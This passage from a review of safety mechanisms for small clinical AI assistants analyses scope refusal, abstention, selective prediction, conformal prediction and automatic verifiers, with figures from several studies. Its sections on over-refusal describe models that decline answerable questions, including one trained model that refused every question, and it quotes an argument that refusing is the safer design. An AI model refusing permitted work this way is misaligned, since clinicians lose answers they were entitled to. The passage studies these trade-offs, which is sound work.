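| 501 versions of written scenarios | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| 100 cases from real discharge records | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All 601 | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The overall figures are low mainly because five in six cases came from written scenarios, where the unsafe choice was easier to recognise. On cases from real records, models with the reminder still chose a harmful action about a quarter of the time. The study produced more than 10 million outputs by repeating the same cases under different conditions, so its very narrow margins of error apply only to these cases.

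The preprint's breakdown by type of pressure also doesn't fit its totals. Without the reminder, the highest rate under any condition was 16.0%, below the reported average of 16.6%. Harmful choices were most common under orders from a superior and least common under neutral wording, but the exact differences are doubtful.

Market Business News reports that the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. It also reports that only 80.4% of the matched groups of ten runs gave the same category of answer every time, and that some of the others switched between safe and harmful choices. The screen in Aletheia cannot vary this way, because the same text always produces the same decision. The news report describes all 20 models as open-weight (downloadable by anyone), but according to the preprint some were proprietary, so the averages may not represent the models a clinic could run itself.

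Earlier research from the same medical school found an effect of similar size in a different experiment. The Independent's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to repeating false medical information, experts warn* reports that researchers inserted one made-up disease, symptom or test into each fictional patient's case. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate cut the models' errors nearly in half.

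Neither study compared an instruction with a screen in code, and choosing among four actions is different from withholding a dose. But both studies support Walusimbi and colleagues' view that an instruction cannot guarantee a refusal. Instructions also change for other reasons; for example, Ren's rewrite for the Zanzibar assistant removed most of its deflections. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, Omar and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests after every model update.

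Unlike a list of markers, a language model given an instruction may understand "gent" or a question that never mentions a dose. A developer can use both, with code to stop the recognisable requests and an instruction to reduce how many of the others get a dangerous answer.

### Allowing only prepared answers

A system can have a list of what it is allowed to say instead of a list of what it refuses. LENOHA, the system in *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication*, uses a list of answers that clinicians prepared for about 4,000 questions on tooth extraction and 1,600 on gastroscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera).

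The system's protection against invented answers depends on sorting messages correctly. The best classifier on local hardware made seven errors on 400 test messages, half clinical and half casual. If it mistakes a clinical question for small talk, the question goes to the language model after all. The 98.3% accuracy measures only the sorting, so it doesn't capture cases where the patient is misled by a correct answer to a slightly different question. Real messages may also be harder to sort, because language models drafted the test messages for specialists to review, and the gastroscopy questions were in grammatical standard Japanese without dialect.

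LENOHA serves patients, but the same design would suit clinicians' questions about doses. Aletheia could show the relevant page of the national dosing table instead of refusing the question about gentamicin. The nurse would get help without the model choosing the dose. Somebody would have to prepare and update the pages, but that is much less work than anticipating every question about diagnosis.

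### Constraining answers with rules

Rules can also restrict what a model recommends without ruling out the subject. Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, used physiological rules to train a 7-billion-parameter model. For each practice question, the model wrote eight answers. A separate program identified the drugs, diseases and other medical terms in each answer and gave it a score:

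S = H × P × (1 − D)

Here *H* measures whether the answer respects the body's safe limits, such as those for potassium in the blood. *P* measures how plausible the links between the answer's medical terms are, and *D* is the severity of the worst drug interaction. Because the factors are multiplied, a severe interaction brings the score close to zero even if the rest of the answer is plausible. The researchers then trained the model to prefer higher-scoring answers and repeated the process five times.

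The new model's answers had an acceptable score 90.8% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a model trained on human preferences. The same program guided the training and judged the results, which favours the new model, but physicians also found fewer physiologically impossible statements in its answers (5.1%, compared with 14.1%). All the test cases were invented. Clinics would run the model without the scoring program, so nothing would stop the 9.2% of answers with unacceptable scores from reaching the clinician. The researchers rated 3.9% of all answers as moderate to severe violations.

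One of the comparison systems checked its answers during use against fixed rules about drugs and physiology, and made up to three attempts to improve an answer that broke one. Afterward, 17.6% of its answers still broke a rule. If it had refused to give those answers, none that it delivered would have broken a listed rule, but it would have declined more than one request in six.

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, found that the share of outputs withheld depends heavily on the model. They added five rule-based checks to several models. The checks tried to repair a faulty output and withheld it for a clinician if the repair failed. On scenarios from patient encounters at three hospital sites, none of the delivered outputs broke a rule, whether the model had 8 or 70 billion parameters. But the system delivered 98% of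 the larger model's outputs and only about 36% of the smaller one's. A system that refused everything would also have a violation rate of zero, so that rate alone doesn't show that a system is useful.

It also doesn't show that the medical content is sound. An emergency physician reviewed 30 delivered outputs from the larger model and rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophic. With one reviewer and so few outputs, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. All five contained clinical reasoning errors that the rules were not designed to detect, such as a misread laboratory result or a missed neurological emergency.

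### The case for scope refusal

Users can plan for a fixed boundary, but not for unpredictable refusals. A midwife who knows that the system never gives doses can keep a dosing table beside her. A fixed boundary is also easy to test and can still work after the model changes. Wu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that it can. When they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model, its rate of rule violations rose by 13 to 38 percentage points, but with the checks in place, almost no violations reached the user. Most of the new faults were badly formatted outputs, so this doesn't show that rules can protect users from a model that has become worse at medicine.

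One of the researchers who tested five models on illogical drug requests argues in Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* that healthcare needs more emphasis on harmlessness "even if it comes at the expense of helpfulness".

Dosing questions are a good candidate for refusal because most of the answers are in printed tables. A nurse would need the table to check the model's number, and could read the dose from it instead.

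### The case against it, and the evidence

The objection that refusal denies help where it is scarcest is serious, because a nurse without a dosing table must still give the baby a dose and would have to rely on memory. In an invented example, the model gives a wrong dose in 20% of cases and the nurse catches a third of those errors, so she gives a wrong dose in about 13% of cases. If the model refuses, she is wrong 5% of the time with a table and 30% of the time from memory. Refusal is then safer when she has a table and more dangerous when she doesn't.

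There is some evidence that refusals lead to fewer useful answers. Ren's assistant gave twice as many essential facts after the rewrite that reduced its deflections. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reviewed 31 studies, nine of which reported problems from refusals, unanswered questions or limits on text length. It groups these problems together, so it's unclear how much refusals contributed.

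*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which experts reviewed 1,000 cases where the model had warned that something in the record looked wrong or harmful. The experts judged 92% of the model's outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but only 28% of the clinicians' decisions justified. The warnings had selected cases where mistakes were likely, but withholding the advice would still have removed a chance to correct many poor decisions. However, the trial found no evidence that the system improved the use of antibiotics (odds ratio 0.86, 95% interval 0.48 to 1.55) or reduced incorrect prescribing of antimalarials. The intervals are wide enough to include a real benefit or harm, and the trial did not test the effect of refusing to give doses.

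Critics also worry that a refusal pushes clinicians to unapproved tools, such as a general chatbot on their own phone. This is plausible, but none of the tests of Aletheia, LENOHA or the rule-based systems followed users after a refusal. The risk should be greatest at clinics with a good connection and smallest at health posts with none, where clinicians can't reach a chatbot. However, losing the system's help may do the most harm at those health posts and the least at well-connected clinics.

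A third worry is that clinicians who have seen the system refuse dangerous questions will assume that any answer it does give is approved. The five harmful outputs reported by Wu and colleagues show that such trust would be misplaced, but not that clinicians have it. The support for this worry is indirect. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* quotes a warning that automation bias makes people more likely to accept errors from models that are generally accurate. A clinic could test the worry by planting the same errors in two practice sessions, one with refusals and one without, and comparing how many errors clinicians catch in each.

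Scope refusal can meet premise 4 for doses if the screen recognises dosing requests and the clinic supplies a dosing table to use instead. It can't meet the premise for diagnosis, where small models make many of their most serious errors, because a diagnostic system that refused to suggest diagnoses would lose its main purpose.

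## Refusing when the model is probably wrong

A diagnostic system could still decline the questions it is likely to get wrong. To abstain this way, it needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. In *selective prediction*, the system ranks its answers by that estimate and withholds the lowest-ranked ones. Its *coverage* is the share of questions it still answers. Lower coverage means fewer wrong answers reach the clinician, but some of the withheld answers would have been right. *Over-refusal* is declining a question that the system would have answered correctly and safely.

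The amount of over-refusal depends on how well the estimate separates wrong answers from correct ones. Real methods fall between a perfect estimate, which would cause no over-refusal, and a worthless one, which would withhold answers at random. If a model is wrong on 14% of questions, withholding at random would block about six correct answers for every wrong one.

### How HARISSA works

Alkiek and colleagues designed HARISSA for a small model that runs on a single local device and cannot pass questions to a larger one. The model can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, which is much slower. HARISSA uses the model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, to choose between these options and to decide whether to answer at all. A *probe* is a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability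 that the answer is correct. The first probe uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, and the second uses the one at the end of the finished answer.

To build the probes, the researchers had a 4-billion-parameter model answer about 10,000 exam questions both ways and graded the results. They fine-tuned the model so that its hidden states carried more information about whether it was right, which hardly changed the answers themselves, and then fitted the probes. Each new question goes through up to four steps:

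1. The first probe estimates whether a direct answer would be right. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system skips the direct answer and goes to step 3.
2. The model answers directly, and the second probe estimates whether that answer is right. If the estimate is high enough, the clinician gets the answer.
3. If not, the system discards the answer, and the model reasons before answering again.
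4. The second probe checks the new answer. If the estimate is below the deferral threshold, the system withholds the answer and leaves the question to the clinician.

The thresholds depend on how much a clinic minds errors, waiting and unanswered questions. HARISSA puts all three into one sum, which it tries to make as small as possible:

R = (share of questions answered wrongly) + λ × (average seconds per question) + μ × (share deferred)

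Here λ is the penalty for each second of waiting and μ is the penalty for each deferral, both measured in wrong answers. For the single device, Alkiek and colleagues set λ at 0.001, so ten more seconds per question count as much as one more wrong answer per hundred questions. The table shows the results with deferral switched off on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The last column is R at that value of λ.

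| How the 4B model answers | Correct | Average time | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 78.8% | 9.8 s | 0.222 |
| Always reasoning first | 86.2% | 81.0 s | 0.219 |
| HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 s | 0.176 |

HARISSA kept nearly all the accuracy gained from reasoning in well under half the time. But few users would wait even close to its 33-second average. The model answered 71% of questions directly, in about 10 seconds, and spent about 90 seconds on each of the rest, which it answered twice. These times are for a data-centre graphics processor, and a phone would be slower.

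### What deferral stopped and what it cost

With deferral switched on, HARISSA withheld its answers to 8.7% of the MedQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 14.3% of all questions to 9.7%, a reduction of 32%. The cost in useful answers follows from these figures:

- Wrong answers withheld: 14.3 − 9.7 = 4.6 points
- Correct answers withheld: 8.7 − 4.6 = 4.1 points

About half of the answers HARISSA withheld were wrong, so it lost nearly one correct answer for each error it stopped. Withholding answers at random would have lost six correct answers per error. HARISSA refused about 5% of the questions it would have answered correctly.

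A reduction of 32% is close to the share of faulty drafts that the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught. But those doctors had to replace the error with something better, while a deferral only removes the model's answer. The model would have been right on 47% of the questions it deferred, so a clinician does better without its answers only if she would get more than 47% of those questions right on her own. The questions are hard for the model and may well be hard for her too. An unsure nurse with nobody to ask could easily score below 47%. She would also have waited about 90 seconds to learn that there was no answer, because the model can defer only after reasoning about its answer.

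The clinic could instead show her the doubtful answer with its estimate. HARISSA already attaches the estimate to every answer it delivers. Unlike the traffic light in the second Lahore trial, a probe needs no extra language models and adds no measurable time.

The deferral threshold needs more care than it got in these experiments. If μ is the penalty for withholding an answer, relative to giving a wrong one, the system should withhold an answer when the estimated chance that it is wrong is greater than μ. Alkiek and colleagues reused their threshold for discarding a direct answer, which they had chosen to balance accuracy against time, instead of setting μ for deferral. With that threshold, a server with four sizes of model deferred no questions on either medical exam, even though 40% of its answers on the second exam were wrong. A clinic has to set its own μ based on what its staff can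 do without an answer.

### Hard medical questions don't look hard

How well deferral works depends on how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On MedQA, a program that saw only the text of the question scored 0.54, so the wording barely predicted which questions the model would get wrong. The probe at the end of the question scored 0.63, and the probe at the end of the answer scored 0.83.

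The first probe was too weak to be useful for medical questions on the device. The best threshold for step 1 was zero, so the model always tried a direct answer. In practice, the system has to write an answer before it can assess its quality. The low score for the question's text also suggests that a clinic could not solve the problem by giving staff a list of difficult-looking questions to keep away from the model.

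Medical knowledge seems particularly hard for this method. On a set of general reasoning puzzles, the answer probe scored 0.92. HARISSA deferred 4.2% of those puzzles, and more than nine in ten of the withheld answers were wrong. A model's hidden states may show when it has lost track of a puzzle but not when it has learned a wrong fact, though Alkiek and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

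The probe's performance also depends on the model and the training questions. Without the fine-tuning, its score for direct answers on MedQA fell from 0.84 to 0.72. With two other model families, it scored 0.77 and 0.73 even after fine-tuning. Alkiek and colleagues also cite a finding by Orgad and colleagues that such probes transfer poorly from one set of questions to another. A clinic therefore can't assume that a probe trained on exam questions will work on its nurses' questions.

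### A guarantee that holds on average

HARISSA offers no guarantee about the errors it lets through. *Conformal prediction* does provide a guarantee, but for a set of possible answers rather than a single one. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to medical exam questions as part of a test called MedAbstain. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers, called the calibration set. Machcha and colleagues used 30% of their questions.
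2. For each one, record how much probability the model gave to the correct option, and subtract that from 1. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
3. Find the score that 90% of the calibration questions do not exceed.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is no higher than that.

Suppose the cut-off in step 3 is 0.85. The system then keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives five diagnoses 60%, 25%, 10%, 3% and 2%, the set contains the first two. The guarantee is

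P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the user will accept, here 10%. Statisticians call this a coverage guarantee, although it concerns how often the set contains the truth and not how many questions the system answers. A large set shows that the model is unsure, so a system could abstain whenever the set contains more than one option.

The guarantee applies only on average across all cases. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients are edge cases. If the sets contained the right diagnosis for 95% of ordinary patients and none of the edge cases, they would still contain it for just over 90% of patients overall, and the guarantee would hold. A clinic could calibrate separately on edge cases, but it would first have to collect enough of them with known answers. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration questions used to set the cut-off, so it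 may not hold for a clinic whose patients, diseases or ways of asking questions are different.

The guarantee also does not apply specifically to the answers that a cautious system would deliver. If a quarter of questions produced a set with a single option, and all the failures were among those, 40% of the delivered answers would be wrong even though the overall guarantee still held.

A small model may also need large sets to meet the guarantee. The standard 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, from the same family as the model in EaseHealth, answered 53% of MedQA questions correctly, and its sets contained an average of 3.4 of the five options. It helps a nurse little to learn that the diagnosis is probably among three or four of five possibilities.

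Conformal prediction needs the probabilities a model gives to each option. A clinic that runs an open model on its own hardware can calculate them, which is one advantage of using a local model. Machcha and colleagues couldn't include OpenAI's reasoning models because the company doesn't release these probabilities.

### Giving the model an option to abstain

A much simpler approach is to let the model choose "I don't know". Machcha and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 questions from MedQA and another 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial collection of clinical questions. They posed each question with and without an option to abstain. They then repeated both versions after using another language model to remove the fact most important to the answer.

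Adding the option to abstain usually made models less certain and more likely to abstain, and it affected their uncertainty more than removing the crucial fact did. Model size made no consistent difference. On the original MedQA questions, Qwen2.5 abstained 19% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 38% with 7 billion and 13% with 14 billion.

Whether the option to abstain reduced errors depended on the model. With Qwen2.5 7B, wrong answers fell from 46% of questions to 24%, and correct ones fell from 54% to 38%. MedGemma abstained on only 0.6% of the original questions and 1% of those with the crucial fact missing, even though it got 58% of the latter wrong.

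People who checked a sample of 49 altered questions judged that an expert would have abstained on 38 of them. Qwen models abstained on only five of those 38, or 13% (95% interval 6% to 27%). They rarely abstained without good reason, doing so on two of the other 11.

Worked examples can sharply change how often a model abstains. When Machcha and colleagues showed Qwen3-14B four solved MedQA questions before each new one, its abstention rate fell from 22% to 1%. Its correct answers rose from 37% to 62%, while wrong answers fell from 41% to 36%. Most of the lost abstentions had therefore been over-refusals. Without examples, the model had also done worse than the smaller Qwen3-8B, so some of its abstentions may have come from confusion about the task.

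The content of the examples probably matters too. In that test, abstaining was never the correct answer in the examples. For the questions with missing facts, the researchers marked abstaining as correct in about a quarter of the examples. Abstention then rose from 13% to 29% for Qwen3-8B but fell from 28% to 10% for Qwen3-14B. A clinic that adds examples to its instructions should include some where declining is the right response, and then measure the effect.

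The wording of the option also affects how often a model chooses it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answer in difficult published cases with one of three phrases, leaving the model with three wrong diagnoses and one safe choice. GPT-5.2, a large cloud model, made the safe choice in just over half of the cases when it was worded "None of the above", in 25% when it was "I don't know" and in 20% when it was "I need assistance". Picking at random among the four options would give 25%. On average across 17 models, the three phrases ranked in the same order, and larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the wording.

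For a model assisting a nurse, "I need assistance" is the most natural of the three because it prompts her to ask someone, but models chose it least. Guo and colleagues also found that adding "I don't know" to the options could increase the number of wrong answers. This seems to contradict MedAbstain, whose results differ by model. With the option available, MedGemma's wrong answers rose slightly, from 47% to 49% or 50%, because it became less accurate and almost never abstained.

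### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Most training rewards a model for right answers and gives it no reason to admit ignorance. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, changed the rewards. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an amount *r* that the researchers varied. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect p − (1 − p) points from answering, so answering pays only when

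p > (1 + r) / 2

If *r* is 0.3, the model should answer only when it has more than a 65% chance of being right. If *r* is −0.5, the threshold is 25%, which is the chance of guessing right on a question with four options. At that setting, abstaining never does better on average than guessing, and neither model abstained.

At a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B answered "I don't know" to 41% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. Granite, which has 2 billion parameters, abstained on every question at the same reward.

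The formula suggests why Granite refused every question. It was right on about 47% of them before training, so if it couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its best strategy at a threshold of 65% was to answer none. The reward sets how cautious a model should be, but it can't enable the model to identify wrong answers. With only about 100 test questions, the percentages could be off by around ten points, but an error that size wouldn't explain Granite's refusal to answer anything.

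Open questions were even harder. Granite almost never said "I don't know" to maths problems without answer options, so the training had no examples of abstention to reward, and afterwards the model never abstained. To fix this, the researchers first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the right answers with "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from 50% to 26%, but correct answers also fell, from 50% to 35%. This matters for clinics because nurses' questions don't come with answer options either.

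*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline questions that could not be answered from the information given, such as a problem with a missing value. The model earned a small reward for declining and a larger one for also identifying what was missing. It lost a point if it declined a question that had an answer. The test questions were mostly general rather than clinical.

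| Version of the model | Answerable questions: correct | Answerable questions: declined | Unanswerable questions: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Before training, with five worked examples | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained with them, no penalty for over-refusal | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Trained with them, full penalty | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

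Liang and colleagues conclude that the final model learned to decline without losing its ability to answer, because it beat the original model on answerable questions. A fairer comparison is with the model in the third row, which was trained without the unanswerable questions. It got 67.5% of answerable questions right, ten percentage points more than the final model. Most of that difference probably comes from over-refusal, which rose from 0.5% to 20.4%.

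The penalty for over-refusal helped, since without it the model declined more than a third of the questions it should have answered. The second row is encouraging for clinics that can't train a model, because five worked examples, including one unanswerable question, produced most of the improvement in declining.

When the model declined an unanswerable question, it also correctly identified the problem in 81% of cases, according to a language model that judged the explanations. This may be the most useful result for a clinician. If the model responds "I can't say without the patient's blood pressure", a midwife can measure it and ask again, whereas a bare "I don't know" doesn't tell her what information is missing. Even if the model should have answered the first time, she loses only a few minutes.

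### What each method costs in correct answers

The medical exam results allow a rough comparison of how many correct answers each method loses. The first three numerical columns give percentages of all questions. The last column gives the loss if the system declined the same number of questions at random.

| Method | Declined | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers lost | Correct lost per wrong avoided | The same, at random |
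|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARISSA, 4B model, MedQA | 8.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| HARISSA, 4B model, MedMCQA | 23.7 | 14.1 | 9.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Option to abstain, Qwen2.5 7B, MedQA | 38.2 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Option to abstain, Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | 7.3 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Reward for abstaining, Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | 41.0 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The methods differ in how well they pick out wrong answers, although the fifth column alone makes them look about equally good. When a model is often wrong, even a poor method can avoid errors while losing relatively few correct answers, because many of the answers it withholds will be wrong anyway. Compared with declining at random, HARISSA on MedQA was by far the most selective, and giving Qwen2.5 7B the option to decline was not much better than chance. The fourth row has the best raw ratio, but it comes from Jha and colleagues'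 small test, where five percentage points are about five questions.

Training made Qwen-3-4B more cautious but no better at choosing when to abstain. Compared with the untrained model, which could also abstain, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions but also 17 fewer correct ones. A clinic might still accept that trade-off for questions where an error could kill someone, but for routine questions it would lose many useful answers.

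### Exam questions are not consultations

All the medical figures in the table come from multiple-choice exams. An exam question normally includes the facts a candidate needs and has one agreed answer. A clinician's question often leaves out something important, and the reply may contain a diagnosis, two tests and a treatment, of which only one is wrong. If the system withholds the whole reply to stop that error, the clinician loses three sound pieces of advice. If it gives the reply a single score, the sound parts may hide the wrong one. None of these studies tested abstention on such replies.

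Free-text answers are also much harder to grade. HARISSA's probes were trained on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions, which a computer could grade by matching letters. A clinic that wanted probes for its own questions would need clinicians to grade thousands of replies.

Edge cases are the biggest concern, because premise 4 relies on refusal to stop errors that clinicians would miss. The exam results don't separate rare conditions from common ones. A model that has seen little about a rare disease may have low confidence and abstain, but it may also mistake the disease for a common one with high confidence, in which case it would not refuse.

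Even on exam questions, HARISSA answered 9.7% of all questions incorrectly, or about one in nine of those it answered. The probe had rated these wrong answers as likely to be right. If they also look right to clinicians, staff will catch a smaller share of them than of the model's errors as a whole, and a clinic that measured its staff's catch rate before switching on abstention would have to measure it again.

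A clinic can test abstention on its own questions before relying on it. The clinic would have the system answer every question, record which answers the system would have withheld, and have experts grade all the answers. At HARISSA's deferral rate on MedQA, collecting 100 withheld answers would take about 1,150 questions. If experts graded half of those 100 as wrong, the true share of wrong answers among withheld ones could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. That is precise enough to show whether abstention beats random refusal, but the clinic would learn almost nothing about edge cases, since the 100 might include only a handful of them.

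## Checking the output automatically before the clinician reads it

A clinic can add a *verifier*, a second program or model that checks each output before the clinician sees it, instead of relying on the small model's estimate of its own accuracy. An output that fails the check can go back to the small model for revision, to the clinician, or to a larger model that takes over the case, which is called *escalation*.

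If the verifier is good enough, the small model's error rate matters much less, because the clinician sees only outputs that have passed its check. Researchers at Optum, an American health-services company, tested this idea on clinical notes.

### How the Optum system checks a note

Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, compared two models that write a note from the transcript of a consultation. One was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that they had fine-tuned on 9,250 transcripts with matching notes. It ran on an Apple computer with 64 GB of memory. The other was GPT-4.1, a large cloud model. Both wrote notes for the same 250 synthetic consultations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, another cloud model, put the notes through four checks:

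- To check the facts, it split the note into separate claims and compared each with the transcript. No more than 10% could be wrong or too unclear to classify.
- To check completeness, it listed the important facts in the transcript. The note had to contain at least 90% of them.
- To check structure, it scored whether the diagnosis fitted the findings, whether the plan fitted the diagnosis, and whether each fact was in the right section. The score had to be at least 0.6 out of 1.
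- To check for dangerous inventions, it graded the severity of each unsupported claim. A single critical one was enough to fail the note.

A note had to pass all four checks. The rule is strict about critical fabrications but looser about minor ones, since a note could pass with three false claims out of 30. In practice, about 1.3% of the claims in the small model's accepted notes counted as errors.

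When a note failed, the model that wrote it received the verifier's objections and rewrote the whole note. While adding a missing fact to one section, the small model sometimes spoiled another, for example by copying the treatment plan into the diagnosis. Telling it to leave the good sections alone didn't work. Fatehi and colleagues therefore wrote a program that takes only the sections with objections from the new draft and keeps the others unchanged.

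### Revision and escalation

| Drafts allowed | Gemma 3 4B: notes that passed | GPT-4.1: notes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26.8% | 74.8% |
| Up to two | 66.0% | 95.6% |
| Up to three | 75.2% | 98.4% |
| Up to five | 83.2% | not tested |

Revision helped the small model far more than the large one, GPT-4.1. Fatehi and colleagues emphasise that the small model's pass rate rose from 26.8% to 83.2%, but it was allowed up to five drafts, while GPT-4.1 was allowed only three. When limited to three drafts, the small model still failed on 62 of the 250 consultations.

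The system then sent those 62 to GPT-4.1, which produced an acceptable note for 61. In total, 99.6% of the consultations ended with an accepted note, compared with 98.4% when GPT-4.1 wrote them all. The difference is only three consultations, and in two of them GPT-4.1's supplier had refused the transcript because it discussed trauma or self-harm. The small model had no such filter and wrote an acceptable note for both.

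The small model's remaining problems included both poor structure and hallucinations. Fatehi and colleagues conclude that its main weakness was putting correct facts in the wrong section. Problems with structure contributed to 56% of its failures, and problems with factual accuracy to only 5%. But its final drafts also contained 13 critical hallucinations, compared with one in GPT-4.1's.

Escalation is better for the clinician than deferral because she gets a finished note, but it requires a connection or a server with a larger model. At a health post with neither, she would have to write or repair a quarter of the notes herself.

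### What a pass is worth

The small model ran locally, but the system verified its output by sending Claude about 36 requests per consultation, many of them containing the full transcript. A clinic that chose a small model to keep patient data on site would lose that benefit. If it has permission to send transcripts to one cloud model, it could probably arrange for a cloud model to write the notes. That would also be cheaper, since GPT-4.1 with the same checks cost 12 cents per note, while the combined system cost about 20 cents, almost all of it for verification.

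Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge both points but answer that the clinic still depends less on a supplier, because three quarters of the notes need no outside model to write them. This helps if the supplier's filter rejects a transcript, but the clinic still can't accept any note without the verifier's supplier. They propose running the verifier locally as a next step, and expect this to be feasible because judging a note is easier than writing one. They haven't tested how small a verifier can be and still work. The verifier also has a lot of text to process, since it took in nearly seven times as much per draft as the small model needed to write a first draft.

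A note that passes Claude's check may also still be clinically wrong. All 13 critical hallucinations were in notes that the system rejected, but this was inevitable because any note with a critical hallucination fails automatically. The same model counted the hallucinations and decided which notes to reject, so if it overlooked one, the note could pass and the hallucination would be missing from the count.

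Fatehi and colleagues checked their verifier indirectly in two ways. They first ran it on the original notes that came with the synthetic consultations. It found 10 critical hallucinations, including a medicine that nobody had mentioned, so it did not flag errors only in notes by the models under test. They also measured how closely the wording of each generated note matched the original, which the verifier was not given for comparison. Accepted notes matched better than rejected ones (0.518 versus 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1). This suggests that the verifier can separate better notes from worse ones, but similar wording is weak evidence that a dose is right.

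Only 32.4% of the original notes passed, mainly because they contained too few of the facts in the transcript. The standard may simply be strict, but revision also made the small model's notes less like the originals, so the verifier may partly favor long lists of facts that clinicians would leave out.

The heart-guideline study by Masimov and colleagues shows that claims can pass an automatic check and still be wrong. Their system also rewrote the claims that its checker rejected. They report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors that the checker was still flagging. From the internist's blind review, they estimate that 3.2% of the claims the checker accepted were also wrong. That would be about 450 wrong claims in 1,920 answers, or roughly one for every four answers (interval: one for every 20 to one for every two).

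The heart-disease system is also closer than Optum's to what a nurse would need from a small model. A note should contain only what happened in the consultation, so all of it can be checked against the transcript. Advice about what may be wrong with a patient has no complete source to check against, and even a guideline covers only part of it. In a single run, the guideline checker caught 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed errors. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%, but the true shares are lower because the checker had caught each of those 59 errors at least once. Fatehi and colleagues limit their conclusion to documents based on a source and leave open whether it applies to less structured tasks.

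### Finding what a note leaves out

Omissions are hard for verifiers to catch, as they are for human readers. To measure how hard, Fox and colleagues took notes that contained all the important facts from a consultation, then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered one in others. Large language models then scored the notes.

The judges scored the faulty copy below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, and chance is 50%. Fox and colleagues tried different wording, asking the judge eight times, and having a program search for better instructions. None of these made the judges useful for finding omissions in single notes.

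The researchers got better results when they had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. They did this in two ways. One used separate steps to list the facts, grade their importance and check them, and flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. The other combined the listing and checking in a single prompt and let the model reason.

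| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes with a critical omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge giving an overall score | 8.3% | not reported | 6.5% |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

The best methods therefore still missed most omissions, catching about as many as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study. They did worst when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. The separate steps caught none of those 57 cases, and the single prompt caught four. These omissions lose the least information, but a doctor who checks the allergy section may miss an allergy recorded in the plan.

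The decision rule mattered as well as the list. In one test, Fox and colleagues applied two rules to the same fact-by-fact results, and each rule flagged 2.1% of complete notes. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions. Flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average.

This exposes a weakness in the Optum rule. Its completeness check lists facts and looks for each one, but a note passes if it contains 90% of them. A note with 19 of 20 facts would pass even if the missing one was a penicillin allergy. The rule rejects any note with a critical hallucination but has no equivalent for critical omissions, and allergies are not among the six categories of fact the check covers. In Fox and colleagues' study of commercial scribes, missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines was the largest group of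 errors.

A clinic would still need another check for false statements, because the method with separate steps was worse at detecting them than an ordinary judge. Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject because their company uses a model judge in production, though their main result is unfavorable to such judges.

### False flags and harmful corrections

The methods flagged few complete notes in the experiment. On notes from commercial scribes, however, the separate steps with the same thresholds flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of notes with no confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

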